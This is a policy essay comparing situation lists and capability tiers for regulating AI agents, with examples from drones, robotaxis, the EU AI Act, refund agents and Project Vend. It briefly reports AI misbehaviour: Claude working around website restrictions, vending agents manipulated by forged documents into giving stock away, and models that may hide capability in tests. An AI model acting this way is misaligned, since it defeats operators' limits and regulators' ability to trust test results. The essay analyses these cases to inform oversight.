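Under the AI Act, a company whose use is not listed in Annex III can put its agent on the market without applying for approval. It decides for itself that the annex does not cover the agent, following the Commission's final guidelines on intended purpose. Under the drone rules, the hospital can't fly its drone until an official has read and approved its assessment.

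A gap in the list therefore burdens different people under the two laws. If the Act omits a dangerous use of AI, the public bears the risk until lawmakers amend it. A drone operator whose harmless flight isn't listed has to apply for authorization and wait. For agents that could do serious and irreversible harm, the drone rule is the better model, because the operator knows most about the planned use and has a reason to produce the evidence.

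The drone rule is tolerable largely because the open category exempts so many flights. Someone filming a beach with a small drone, for example, doesn't have to read a standard scenario. Lawmakers defined that category by weight, height and distance, which are easy to measure. An open category for AI agents would need limits nearly as easy to check, such as how much money an agent can move, which systems it can change and whether someone can undo its actions.

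## What happens in a situation that nobody foresaw?

A hospital that wants to fly a drone on an unlisted route can wait for a decision before the drone takes off. But a car or an AI agent may encounter an unlisted situation halfway through a job. Under a situation list, it is then not allowed to continue, but this rule works only if something detects that the situation is unlisted.

Sometimes the system detects that a situation is not on its list, as the refund agent does when a customer asks for 210 euros. Sometimes it doesn't and carries on as usual, for example when thieves make requests from verified accounts. A listed situation can also change before the work is finished, as when fog sets in during a robotaxi trip.

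### How a car leaves its ODD

A self-driving car has to compare its surroundings with its ODD throughout a trip and use its fallback when they no longer match. Under the UN rules of June 2026, some systems rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, and others work without one. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, a system with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before it hands over. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. China's new national standard has a similar rule for level 3 cars, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

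The UN rules specify when a car must reach this state, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs calls for a full stop with the parking brake on, and lists four possible places to stop: in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. These carry very different risks, since a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* recommends a hierarchy of fallback states for this reason. A car with one dirty camera might still drive to a car park, while one that has lost most of its sensors may have to stop where it is.

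Handing control to a person can also fail. In autumn 2026 four countries and a road-safety group proposed changes, summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, under which the car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the person drove unsafely. If the person was not properly engaged when time ran out, the car would stop itself. An AI agent that escalates to an employee needs a similar arrangement, because the employee may be away. Its permission should set a time limit for the reply and a safe action to take if none comes.

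### When conditions change midway

A change in the weather can make a car unsafe even if the car responds correctly. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, uses the example of one car following another. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. If it starts to rain and the safe distance becomes 80 metres, the car has to open the gap by another 30 metres. When it drives 10 km/h slower than the car in front, the gap grows by about 2.8 metres per second, so the car is too close for around 11 seconds.

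The institute's researchers use two thresholds to decide whether the car should carry on. One is for the braking capacity it needs to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes hard, and the other is for the time it takes to become safe again. If the car can't meet these thresholds, it should switch to its fallback.

Stopping midway can be a problem for the refund agent too. Suppose it has cancelled an order and is about to pay the customer when the shop's security team reports that someone may have stolen the account. If the agent stops there, an honest customer has neither the goods nor the money, but if it continues, it may pay a thief. Programmers often handle such cases by joining the steps into a single transaction, which either completes or has no effect. Where that isn't possible, the list entry should specify where the agent can safely stop.

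### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the company had about 1,000 cars in the city and that the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked the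 road while they waited for an answer.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo reportedly had in the city. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Wang's figure seems more plausible, since one car could stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars held up emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing crews answering two fire calls, including the one at the substation.

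Some robotaxis also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

An ODD has the same limitation, because it normally describes the conditions for a single car. Most of the stalled cars may have been within their ODD, since they had a procedure for traffic lights that are out. Waymo had not prepared for so many cars needing the same group of helpers at once. A permit could address this with a fleet-wide condition, such as allowing no new trips while cars are waiting more than a minute for remote help.

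Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. It has since changed its system so that, once it notifies the whole fleet of a regional outage, the cars can cross junctions with dark traffic lights without remote help. This should prevent a similar backlog, but it removes a human check, and Waymo's account does not give a figure for how often that check had caught a mistake. The company also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without those figures, the city can't easily judge how well the fleet would operate after an earthquake.

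Regulators are still working out how to handle this kind of failure. In October 2026, Britain suggested that the UN group consider rules for what a car should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

### Why detection is the weak point

A fallback is useful only if the car detects that it needs one. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper by Ryan and McDermid for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, explains why this is hard for systems that learn from data. With an ordinary machine, a simple sensor can show when conditions are outside the permitted range. For example, engineers can fit a thermometer to a pump built to work below 40 degrees.

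People describe a car's operational design domain (ODD) in terms such as rain, darkness and types of road. But a learned system works with arrays of numbers, and the cases in which it fails may have nothing in common that a person would recognize. Ryan and McDermid show an image-recognition system that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Probably nobody would have thought to put painted walls in an ODD. They also note that fog or rain may not be as difficult for the software as for people.

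The most serious example cited is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path. Checking the road, weather and light would probably not have revealed any problem.

Ryan and McDermid argue that writing a more detailed ODD or adding training data closes only some of the gaps and can create false confidence. They propose probing the trained system to find out where it works, then building detectors and other safeguards around the gaps. This proposal is less convincing than their account of the problem, because they report no tests of it and admit that they don't know how feasible it is. Retraining could also move the gaps, so engineers would have to repeat the work.

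Language-model agents probably have similar gaps. The refund agent might handle a short complaint correctly but mishandle the same complaint when a customer pastes it under 20 older emails. Few people writing a list entry would think to limit email length.

### An ODD check for agents

*Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate operational design domain (ODD) check for agents based on language models. Its example is a care robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed. Before the robot sets out, the user layer checks its plan against the instructions and rules. The operational layer then checks whether the robot's surroundings are within its ODD, and the functional layer controls its movements as it works. Like a car's ODD, the robot's covers obstacles and visibility, but it also covers access rights and privacy.

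The operational layer is more useful than a simple choice between working and stopping because it can block part of a plan and allow the rest. For example, room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot skips it. The corridor to room 12 is dim, so the robot may use it only at a limited speed. The layer also sets how much autonomy the robot has, which tools it may use and how long it may work before the next checkpoint.

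The probability that all three layers do their job is

Pr(safe) = *p*(user) × *p*(operational, given user) × *p*(functional, given both).

Suppose the user and functional layers each work 99 percent of the time, but the operational layer works only 80 percent of the time. The whole system then works about 78 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.80 × 0.99). Even if the other two layers were perfect, that figure could not exceed 80 percent, so a weak check of the operational design domain (ODD) limits the safety of the whole system.

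The operational layer's result depends on an estimate of the surroundings, and a wrong estimate can make an unfamiliar situation look permitted. If the same language model makes the plan and estimates the surroundings, a single misunderstanding can cause both layers to fail. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models, but they note that the leading models share much of their training data. Their architecture is still only an outline, and the probabilities would have to come from real use.

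### Whether agents notice and stop

Available test results are only indirect evidence of whether agents notice that they are out of scope. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark of 16 popular agents, none of which scored above 60 percent for safety. The score was 68.4 percent for content safety but only 30.4 percent for behaviour safety. Those agents are older than today's, and an agent can fail such a test for reasons unrelated to its scope. A more relevant result comes from runtime monitoring, which found between 5.2 and 6.8 minor rule violations per session that went entirely undetected without it.

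Software outside the model can be very good at enforcing rules already written. In retail and airline tests, one such system achieved perfect compliance with rules about the order of actions. Such a system could ensure that the refund agent verifies every customer before paying, but it would not help in a situation that no rule covers.

An agent may notice a limit and still not respect it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The retailer's fallback should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. If refunds have to stop, the payment system itself should reject them.

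### The refund agent in a product recall

Suppose the retailer recalls a 40-euro kettle that can catch fire. The agent normally receives two refund requests a day for this kettle, but by the next morning there are 6,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Some of these claims are clearly outside the agent's list. A man who received his kettle as a gift has no order in the shop's records, so the agent passes him to an employee. The more difficult claims look ordinary. A verified customer wants 40 euros back for an order, and her claim meets every condition for a single refund. But the agent may follow its usual procedure and tell her to post the kettle back without warning her to stop using it. It may also pay people whom the manufacturer has already compensated. The same problems affect claims that were ordinary refunds when the agent started on them but were still in progress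 when the recall began.

The clearest sign of trouble is a surge in claims, which a simple counter can detect without a language model. The counter could raise an alarm when claims for one product reach ten times their usual level. It would catch only this kind of unfamiliar situation, and would miss a recall of something the shop had sold to only a dozen people.

The agent's daily cap of 5,000 euros also limits the damage, because it stops the agent after 125 kettle refunds. At that rate, however, the 6,000 claims would take 48 days, even if the agent paid no other refunds. The retailer could respond in several ways:

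| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse all kettle claims for now | No wrong payments, but 6,000 customers wait and some may keep using a dangerous kettle |
| Escalate every claim to an employee | 500 hours of work at five minutes per claim, or more than six working days for ten people |
| Continue with a higher daily cap | 7,200 euros lost if 3 percent of claims are false or duplicates, and customers may get no safety warning |

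Continuing is the cheapest way to settle the claims unless employees cost less than 14.40 euros an hour. But that calculation leaves out the risk of fire, and nobody could have known on the first morning that only 3 percent of the claims were bad.

Escalating the recall once would be better than escalating 6,000 claims separately. The agent could pause all kettle claims, ask a manager what to do and tell each customer to unplug the kettle. The manager could then add a temporary entry for this kettle, with a higher cap, a check for earlier payments and an expiry date. Like a doctor who uses a device off-label, the manager takes responsibility for going beyond the original list. Waymo's change after the power cut works similarly, with one message about an outage replacing thousands of separate requests.

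This works only if the retailer has decided in advance what the agent may do after it stops its normal work. Under a strict list, the agent is not allowed to send even the safety warning unless an entry permits it.

Refusing would be a worse default for an agent that orders urgent medicine for a hospital, where a delay could do more harm than an occasional wrong order. Such an agent needs a human on call and a minimum service it can keep providing, such as repeating the last order a pharmacist approved.

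### How tiers deal with new situations

Under a tier system, the agent could keep working during the recall with the same safeguards as before. This is an advantage for the dangers those safeguards address, because the developer doesn't have to foresee every place where someone might make a dangerous request. If someone asks the shop's agent for help with a chemical weapon, the developer's filter should block the answer, even if the retailer never imagined such a request.

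The same filter doesn't prevent the mistake with the kettles. A model can be below every capability threshold and still tell customers to post a kettle that could catch fire, because its tier's tests don't cover recalls. A more capable model might recognize that customers need a warning, but it might also be better at finding ways around the daily cap. Its tier doesn't show which it would do in the retailer's shop.

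New abilities can also appear between tests, and a developer may underestimate them, as OpenAI did with the model that broke into Hugging Face. A deployer can extend an agent's abilities by connecting new tools, without the developer repeating any tests. Until someone tests the model again, it may run with safeguards chosen for a weaker system.

A new model also weakens the evidence behind a situation list. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the rules can stay the same, but someone has to measure again how reliably the agent follows them. Until then, the list may still limit the damage. An agent that can only read orders and issue refunds of up to 200 euros can do little more harm with better programming skills, unless it can use them to bypass those limits. The retailer is unlikely to find out whether it can by testing refunds, so it also needs the developer's capability tests.

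## How far does evidence from one situation apply to another?

The two methods make opposite assumptions about whether test results apply to other situations. Under a situation list, each situation needs its own evidence, so a clean record on clothing refunds doesn't authorize a retailer's agent to handle electronics refunds. A tier system assumes that a model keeps an ability found in testing wherever people use it. Taken literally, the first assumption makes testing too expensive. The second is reasonable for some dangerous abilities, but much less so for an agent's reliability at its job.

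### How many trials one situation needs

Suppose the retailer wants to show that its agent makes a wrong payment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 refunds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95 percent confidence, the retailer can rule out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives an upper limit of

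*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The retailer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in all.

At 100 refunds a day, 30,000 trials take 300 days. But the agent's performance may also depend on the type of product, the payment method, the customer's language and the reason for the refund. If each of these has five possible values, there are 5^4, or 625, situations. Testing the agent separately in each one would take 18.75 million trials, or about 514 years of the shop's refunds. Testing with simulated customers would be much faster, but then the retailer would have to show that the results apply to real ones.

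The trials also have to be independent. If a tester generates 30,000 requests by changing the names in 300 emails, the result is worth closer to 300 trials.

### What pooling saves

The retailer can reduce the work by pooling, which means counting trials from similar situations together. The table applies if the retailer spreads its trials evenly over all 625 situations and sees no failures.

| Claim: the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for... | Trials needed |
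|---|---|
| each of the 625 situations | 18,750,000 |
| each pair of values, such as electronics bought with a gift card, on average | 750,000 |
| each single value, such as electronics, on average | 150,000 |
| all refunds, on average | 30,000 |

Pooling requires fewer trials because it supports claims about the average across situations rather than about each situation. In the last row, each situation gets only 48 trials, too few on their own to rule out a failure rate of 6 percent.

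Suppose the agent fails 2 percent of the time when a French-speaking customer returns a damaged phone bought with a gift card, and never fails otherwise. Its average failure rate across the 625 situations is about 1 in 31,000, well within the retailer's target, but those customers face 200 times the target rate. There is a 38 percent chance that all 48 trials of their situation succeed and nobody notices the problem. If a recall made their situation half of all refunds, the average failure rate would rise to 1 percent without any change in the agent.

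Statisticians often use a compromise called partial pooling, in which each situation borrows some evidence from the others. One version estimates a situation's failure rate as

(*x* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*),

where *x* is the number of failures in that situation's *n* trials, and *a* and *b* summarize results elsewhere. Say the other situations suggest a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the analyst gives them the weight of 1,000 trials, so *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 999.9. One failure in 48 trials then raises the estimate to about 1 in 950. That is a strong warning, but far less extreme than the 1 in 48 that the situation's own results would suggest.

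Evidence from one situation should get less weight in another the more the two differ, but the difference is hard to judge when failures are rare. If no trial fails anywhere, the results reveal almost nothing about how much the situations differ, so the decision to pool them has to rest on knowledge of how the system works. Pooling results across card types makes sense if the same few lines of ordinary code refund every kind of bank card. Pooling across languages is riskier, because the model may understand complaints better in English than in Finnish.

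### California's credit for miles driven elsewhere

California's rules let manufacturers of self-driving trucks, but not cars, count test miles driven elsewhere. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the final rules, each of the two testing phases requires 500,000 miles, and up to 400,000 of them may be driven in other places. The other 100,000 must be driven in California, within the intended operational design domain (ODD).

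Counting miles driven outside California makes a large difference to what the mileage can show. If we treat each mile as a trial, a million miles without a certain kind of failure gives an upper limit of 3 such failures per million miles. If only the 200,000 Californian miles count, the limit is 15 per million. The limit of 3 per million holds only if the roads elsewhere are as demanding as California's.

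The out-of-state ODD must therefore be the "same or comparable". California DMV considers an ODD the same if the testing conditions are identical, and comparable if it is similar enough in key respects, such as road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings. To claim the credit, the manufacturer must report its out-of-state mileage, along with the previous year's system failures, collisions and hard braking. The department then judges whether this evidence can reliably show safety in California.

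These criteria are sensible but qualitative, and two roads can match on most of them yet differ in an important way. Interstate 10 in west Texas and Interstate 5 in California's Central Valley are both long, fairly straight freeways with similar signs and hot summers, but the Central Valley gets dense ground fog in winter. The rules require testing in all the conditions in which the truck is meant to operate. They don't set a minimum mileage for each, however, so a few foggy trips might be enough to comply.

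The Californian miles could be a better test of comparability. Serious crashes are too rare to compare, but hard braking is common enough. If a company's trucks brake hard three times as often per mile in California as in Texas, the department has good reason to doubt that the Texas miles apply to California, even if the roads seem similar.

California also gives a company some credit for its own earlier evidence. To extend a deployment permit, a manufacturer has to drive 25,000 test miles with a car or 250,000 with a heavy truck, half the mileage of a single testing phase. The requirement is the same whether the company adds Saturdays or a new type of road, although the earlier evidence is probably far more relevant to Saturdays. Small enough changes need no amended application. A company can raise a vehicle's top speed by up to 15 mph without one, but going from 45 to 60 mph lengthens the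 braking distance by nearly 80 percent.

### Project Vend at the office and the newspaper

Anthropic's shopkeeping experiment, Project Vend, shows that a good record in one place can be a poor predictor of results in another. In the second phase, an AI agent ran vending machines in the company's San Francisco, New York and London offices. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

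Several things had changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer, better models. The agent could also see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before it made an offer. After the chief-executive agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals.

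Gardhouse and colleagues write that "the same system" then lost more than 1,000 dollars at the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, the Journal's reporter, contradicts this in her account, which To Vima republished. The newspaper first received the older version, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lost the money under that version.

The older version followed its rules while only a handful of people used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging.

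After a week, the improved version took over, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the chief-executive agent. For a while it refused to cut prices. Then the first journalist presented forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents eventually accepted the documents, and everything was free again. Stern does not give a separate loss for this version.

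So the 1,000 dollars can't be compared directly with the improved system's results in Anthropic's offices. The newspaper trial is still a reason not to rely on the office results, since the improved system mostly avoided losses in the offices but gave its goods away at the newspaper. But Anthropic chose the newspaper because it was an unusually hostile place, and the agent might have had no trouble in another office where people only wanted to buy snacks.

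The 3/*n* limit applies only if future customers resemble the ones in the test. A journalist who tries one trick after another is looking for the rare conversation that makes the agent fail, so thousands of ordinary sales provide little evidence about how it will respond to her. When people can profit from a failure, as with refunds, a list entry should be based partly on tests by people trying hard to cheat the agent.

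The agent's weakness had been visible at Anthropic, where staff talked the first version into selling metal cubes at a loss and one employee later convinced the second that a whole department had voted for a name. This evidence of failure applied to the newspaper much better than the evidence of success did. This is probably true in general, because one failure proves that a system can fail in a certain way, while a clean record may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right trick.

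### Counting settings as well as trials

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's generalizability as consistently high performance across different instructions, tasks, environments and fields, especially ones absent from its training data. The survey found no standard way to define the scope of such a claim. Researchers might call an agent generalizable because it can move objects in several rooms, or because it can shop and book travel on different websites.

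As a remedy, they propose placing each agent in a hierarchy, such as one that narrows from web tasks to travel to ticket booking. For example, a developer might guarantee that an agent can complete bookings on at least 80 percent of airline websites without help.

If an agent succeeded on all 14 of 14 randomly chosen sites, that would support a guarantee that it works on at least 80 percent of sites. An agent that worked on fewer than 80 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of that result (0.8^14 is about 0.044). A guarantee of 99 percent would need 299 sites. In both cases, the tester has to count sites rather than bookings, because 10,000 bookings on Delta's website are evidence about only one airline.

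Anthropic's three offices were a small sample. They were in different cities, but the customers all worked for one AI company, so even many thousands of sales to them could not have shown how the agent would handle reporters.

A guarantee of 80 percent also doesn't identify the sites where the agent fails. To write a list entry, the deployer would need to name the sites that passed, or require a trial booking on each new site before the agent spends a customer's money.

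### Test scores and real businesses

A simulation lets developers test an agent much more often than they could in a real shop. Andon Labs, the start-up that worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, created *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model 500 dollars and a simulated year to run a vending machine. It includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged about 15,500 dollars at the end of the simulated year and Claude Opus 5 about 11,200, over five runs each.

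Results in real shops have been much more mixed. Andon Labs also put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. The shop's funds had fallen from 100,000 dollars to 60,000 in about five months, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

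This comparison is not a controlled test of the simulation. Luna may use a different model from the ones at the top of the table, and new shops often lose money. A shop with staff and a three-year lease is also a much harder business than a simulated machine that costs 2 dollars a day. But someone who treated the score as a measure of the ability to run a business would overlook those differences. Price, weather and season determine sales in the simulation, while the agent in San Francisco had to choose things that people wanted to buy.

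PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a much better start at a Stockholm café that the same company had handed to an agent called Mona. Two weeks is too short to judge a café, especially one that is a novelty. Still, the two cases suggest that results can vary widely between businesses even when the same company sets up the agents.

Hospitals have had this problem with far simpler AI. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays. Epic, a large maker of hospital software, had reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the system scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. The retinal software's drop of about ten percentage points between laboratory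 and clinic was mild by comparison.

The Michigan team could discover this from the hospital's own records. A retailer can do something similar by letting an agent recommend refunds for a few weeks while employees make the decisions. This costs little and tests the agent on the retailer's own customers, although it may miss cheats who appear only after the agent can issue refunds itself.

### What capability tests can establish

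The question behind capability-tier tests is easier to answer in one respect. A developer testing for dangerous cyber ability wants to know whether the model can break into a well-protected system at all, so one clear success is enough. If the model does it in a laboratory, it can very probably do it elsewhere with the same tools. The retailer needs to know that its agent will pay the right person almost every time, and one correct payment is hardly any evidence of that.

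A failed capability test is much less informative than a successful one. Suppose a model attempts an attack 100 times and never succeeds. By the 3/*n* rule, its success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and at that rate a criminal who made 1,000 attempts could expect 30 successes. Better tools might raise the rate further, even if the model used its full ability in the test. Developers therefore have good reason to put a model in a higher tier after a success, but they need a safety margin before using failures to place it in a lower one.

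So the assumption behind tiers is fairly sound when a test finds a dangerous ability. The difference between Vending-Bench and the San Francisco shop suggests that it is weak when someone uses a general score to predict how well an agent will do a particular job.

### When the model changes

If the retailer replaces the agent's model, then strictly speaking the new agent has completed none of the 30,000 trials behind its list entry.

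California requires an amended permit for seven kinds of changes to a deployed vehicle, and software updates are not among them. Manufacturers must also certify that they will update the driving system when safety requires it. A rule that voided the permit after each update would discourage companies from fixing faults. But the present rule could let a company replace most of its driving software and still rely on miles driven by the old version. Medical regulators handle this problem by approving change control plans in advance.

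The retailer can reuse some of its old evidence by giving both models the same recorded requests and comparing their decisions. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement.

If the old model had 30,000 clean trials and the two models agree on another 30,000 requests, the new model's failure rate is probably below 2 in 10,000. The confidence is somewhat lower than 95 percent because both limits have to hold. The comparison needs as many requests as the original test, but a computer can run it overnight, and people need to examine only the disagreements.

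This works best when the agent makes a single decision about each request. In a long conversation, the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so a recording soon differs from what would have happened with the new model. The retailer could instead start the new model on live refunds of up to 20 euros and raise the limit as it completes more trials without a failure. At 100 refunds a day, a month without a failure would give the retailer 3,000 clean trials, enough to support a claim that the model fails on at most 1 in 1,000 small refunds. The retailer would still need separate evidence for refunds of 200 euros, which are far more attractive to thieves.

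## How can developers and AI systems game each method?

A company can game a situation list by carefully wording its product description, since permission depends on that description. In a tier system, test results determine the safeguards, so a developer can gain by making its model look weak. Regulators have long experience with misleading descriptions, but misleading test results are harder to deal with, partly because the model itself may produce them.

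To outsiders, gaming often looks like an honest mistake or disagreement. A company that calls its agent an assistant may believe the label is accurate, and a company that runs too few attempts in a test may only have a small budget. Because bad faith is hard to prove, rules work better when they make gaming unprofitable.

### Selling for a use while disclaiming it

Suppose a software company sells an office agent for "any task". Its website shows a manager using the agent to rank job applicants, but its terms of service forbid using it for recruitment. The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose and lists recruitment as a high-risk use in Annex III, so the company might hope that its terms exempt it from the high-risk duties.

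Draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 would block this route. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The Commission considers a disclaimer in the terms of service "insufficient" if the provider's examples or product positioning promote high-risk uses anyway. Any limits must be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials.

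DLA Piper interprets this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). Many vendors advertise general tools for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, so the presumption could affect a large part of the market.

A careful vendor may still escape the high-risk duties by removing recruitment from its advertisements, contracts and manuals, even if it suspects that some customers will rank applicants anyway. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that foreseeable misuse does not in itself become part of a system's intended purpose. Under the draft, the vendor's descriptions should be consistent, but the agent doesn't have to refuse requests to rank applicants. A built-in refusal would be better evidence of the vendor's intentions, because customers can't ignore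 it as easily as a contract clause.

The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were due in February 2026 but were still a draft in early December. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the Commission's help site, lists 23 July as the end of the consultation. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

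### Splitting a system or adding a reviewer

A company can also divide a regulated job among several agents. For example, one could put CVs into a common format, another could score them and a third could arrange interviews. The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. The company could therefore claim exemptions for some of the agents.

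The European Commission answers in the draft that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". If the agents' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the exemptions for single parts no longer apply. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thinks this effectively rules out "artificial segmentation" of agentic systems. For recruitment, the likely results are:

| What the agent does | Likely result under the draft |
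|---|---|
| Puts CVs into a common format or finds duplicates | Exempt |
| Plans interview meetings | Exempt |
| Labels applications "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk |
| Ranks applicants for a manager, who then decides | High-risk |
| Formats CVs for other agents that together shape who gets the job | High-risk |

The draft is less clear about whether harmless parts are exempt. One paragraph could exempt parts that are "genuinely separable", but a later one seems to deny the exemption to any part of an agentic system. Taken literally, the later paragraph would classify an agent that only books interview rooms as high-risk, which is hard to justify.

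Vendors may also try having a person approve each result, but under the draft this "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if a vendor could use it to avoid the other requirements. A vendor also can't call a task preparatory if its software recommends a specific decision about a case.

The provider still classifies its own system first. To claim an exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification and penalize a provider that chose it to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) adds that customers won't buy a system if they disagree with its classification. That may be true of cautious customers, but an employer who wants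 ranking software without the paperwork also wants a lenient classification, just as the vendor does.

### Choosing a label outside the rules

Tesla has long classified its Full Self-Driving software as level 2, or driver assistance, which needs no autonomous-vehicle permit in California, though the software can steer, brake and change lanes through a city. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In 2020 the company's lawyers told California's DMV that its city-driving feature would stay at level 2 even after full release.

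Tesla's label is not obviously false, because under J3016 a level reflects how the manufacturer designed a feature to work, and Tesla tells its drivers to supervise. But a company can therefore stay outside the permit system by requiring someone to watch, however rarely the car needs help. As the software improves, drivers have less to do and probably pay less attention, so they may miss the few serious errors that remain.

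Under California's 2026 rules, officials deciding whether a vehicle counts as autonomous may rely on the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources, according to the California DMV. If a company filmed its car crossing a city with nobody watching the road, officials could weigh the film against the company's paperwork. A customer's video would be weaker evidence because it may show someone misusing a level 2 system. The rules make the label easier to challenge, but Tesla can still argue that its design requires a supervising driver.

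The DMV has achieved more against Tesla's advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver assistance deceptively. In February 2026 it dropped a threatened 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence, after the company stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing. This corrected what Tesla told buyers but did not change how its system is classified.

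In 2021, the federal regulator NHTSA tried another approach, ordering manufacturers to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems as well as higher-level ones. A company gains less from labeling its system at a lower level if some duties apply to lower and higher levels alike.

An AI vendor could copy Tesla's approach by calling its refund agent an assistant because an employee clicks "approve" before each payment. A regulator could test that claim by checking the log. If employees approve 9,990 of 10,000 refunds within two seconds each, the agent is in effect making the decisions.

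### Wellness products and decision support

A product's label can determine whether the FDA reviews it. The agency's general wellness policy exempts low-risk products meant only to support a healthy lifestyle, such as a wristband that counts steps. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness bands, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but the FDA thought such estimates were inherently tied to diagnosing hypertension.

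In January 2026 the FDA revised its policy to let a non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure count as a wellness product, provided its maker has validated the readings and doesn't offer them for diagnosing or managing a disease. This moved the boundary much closer to where Whoop had wanted it. The change may suit healthy people who track their fitness, but a man who sees 165 over 100 on his wrist could change his medication regardless of the label.

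The FDA also relaxed its guidance on decision-support software that month. Its 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of several options. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption.

One of those conditions is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A maker has an incentive to judge its own explanations clear enough, and a busy doctor may not read them. Another condition, which excludes software that analyses medical images, is much harder to game. The maker of IDx-DR could not avoid review by calling its product decision support. A list for AI agents should rely on conditions like the one about images where possible.

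### Widening a use in small steps

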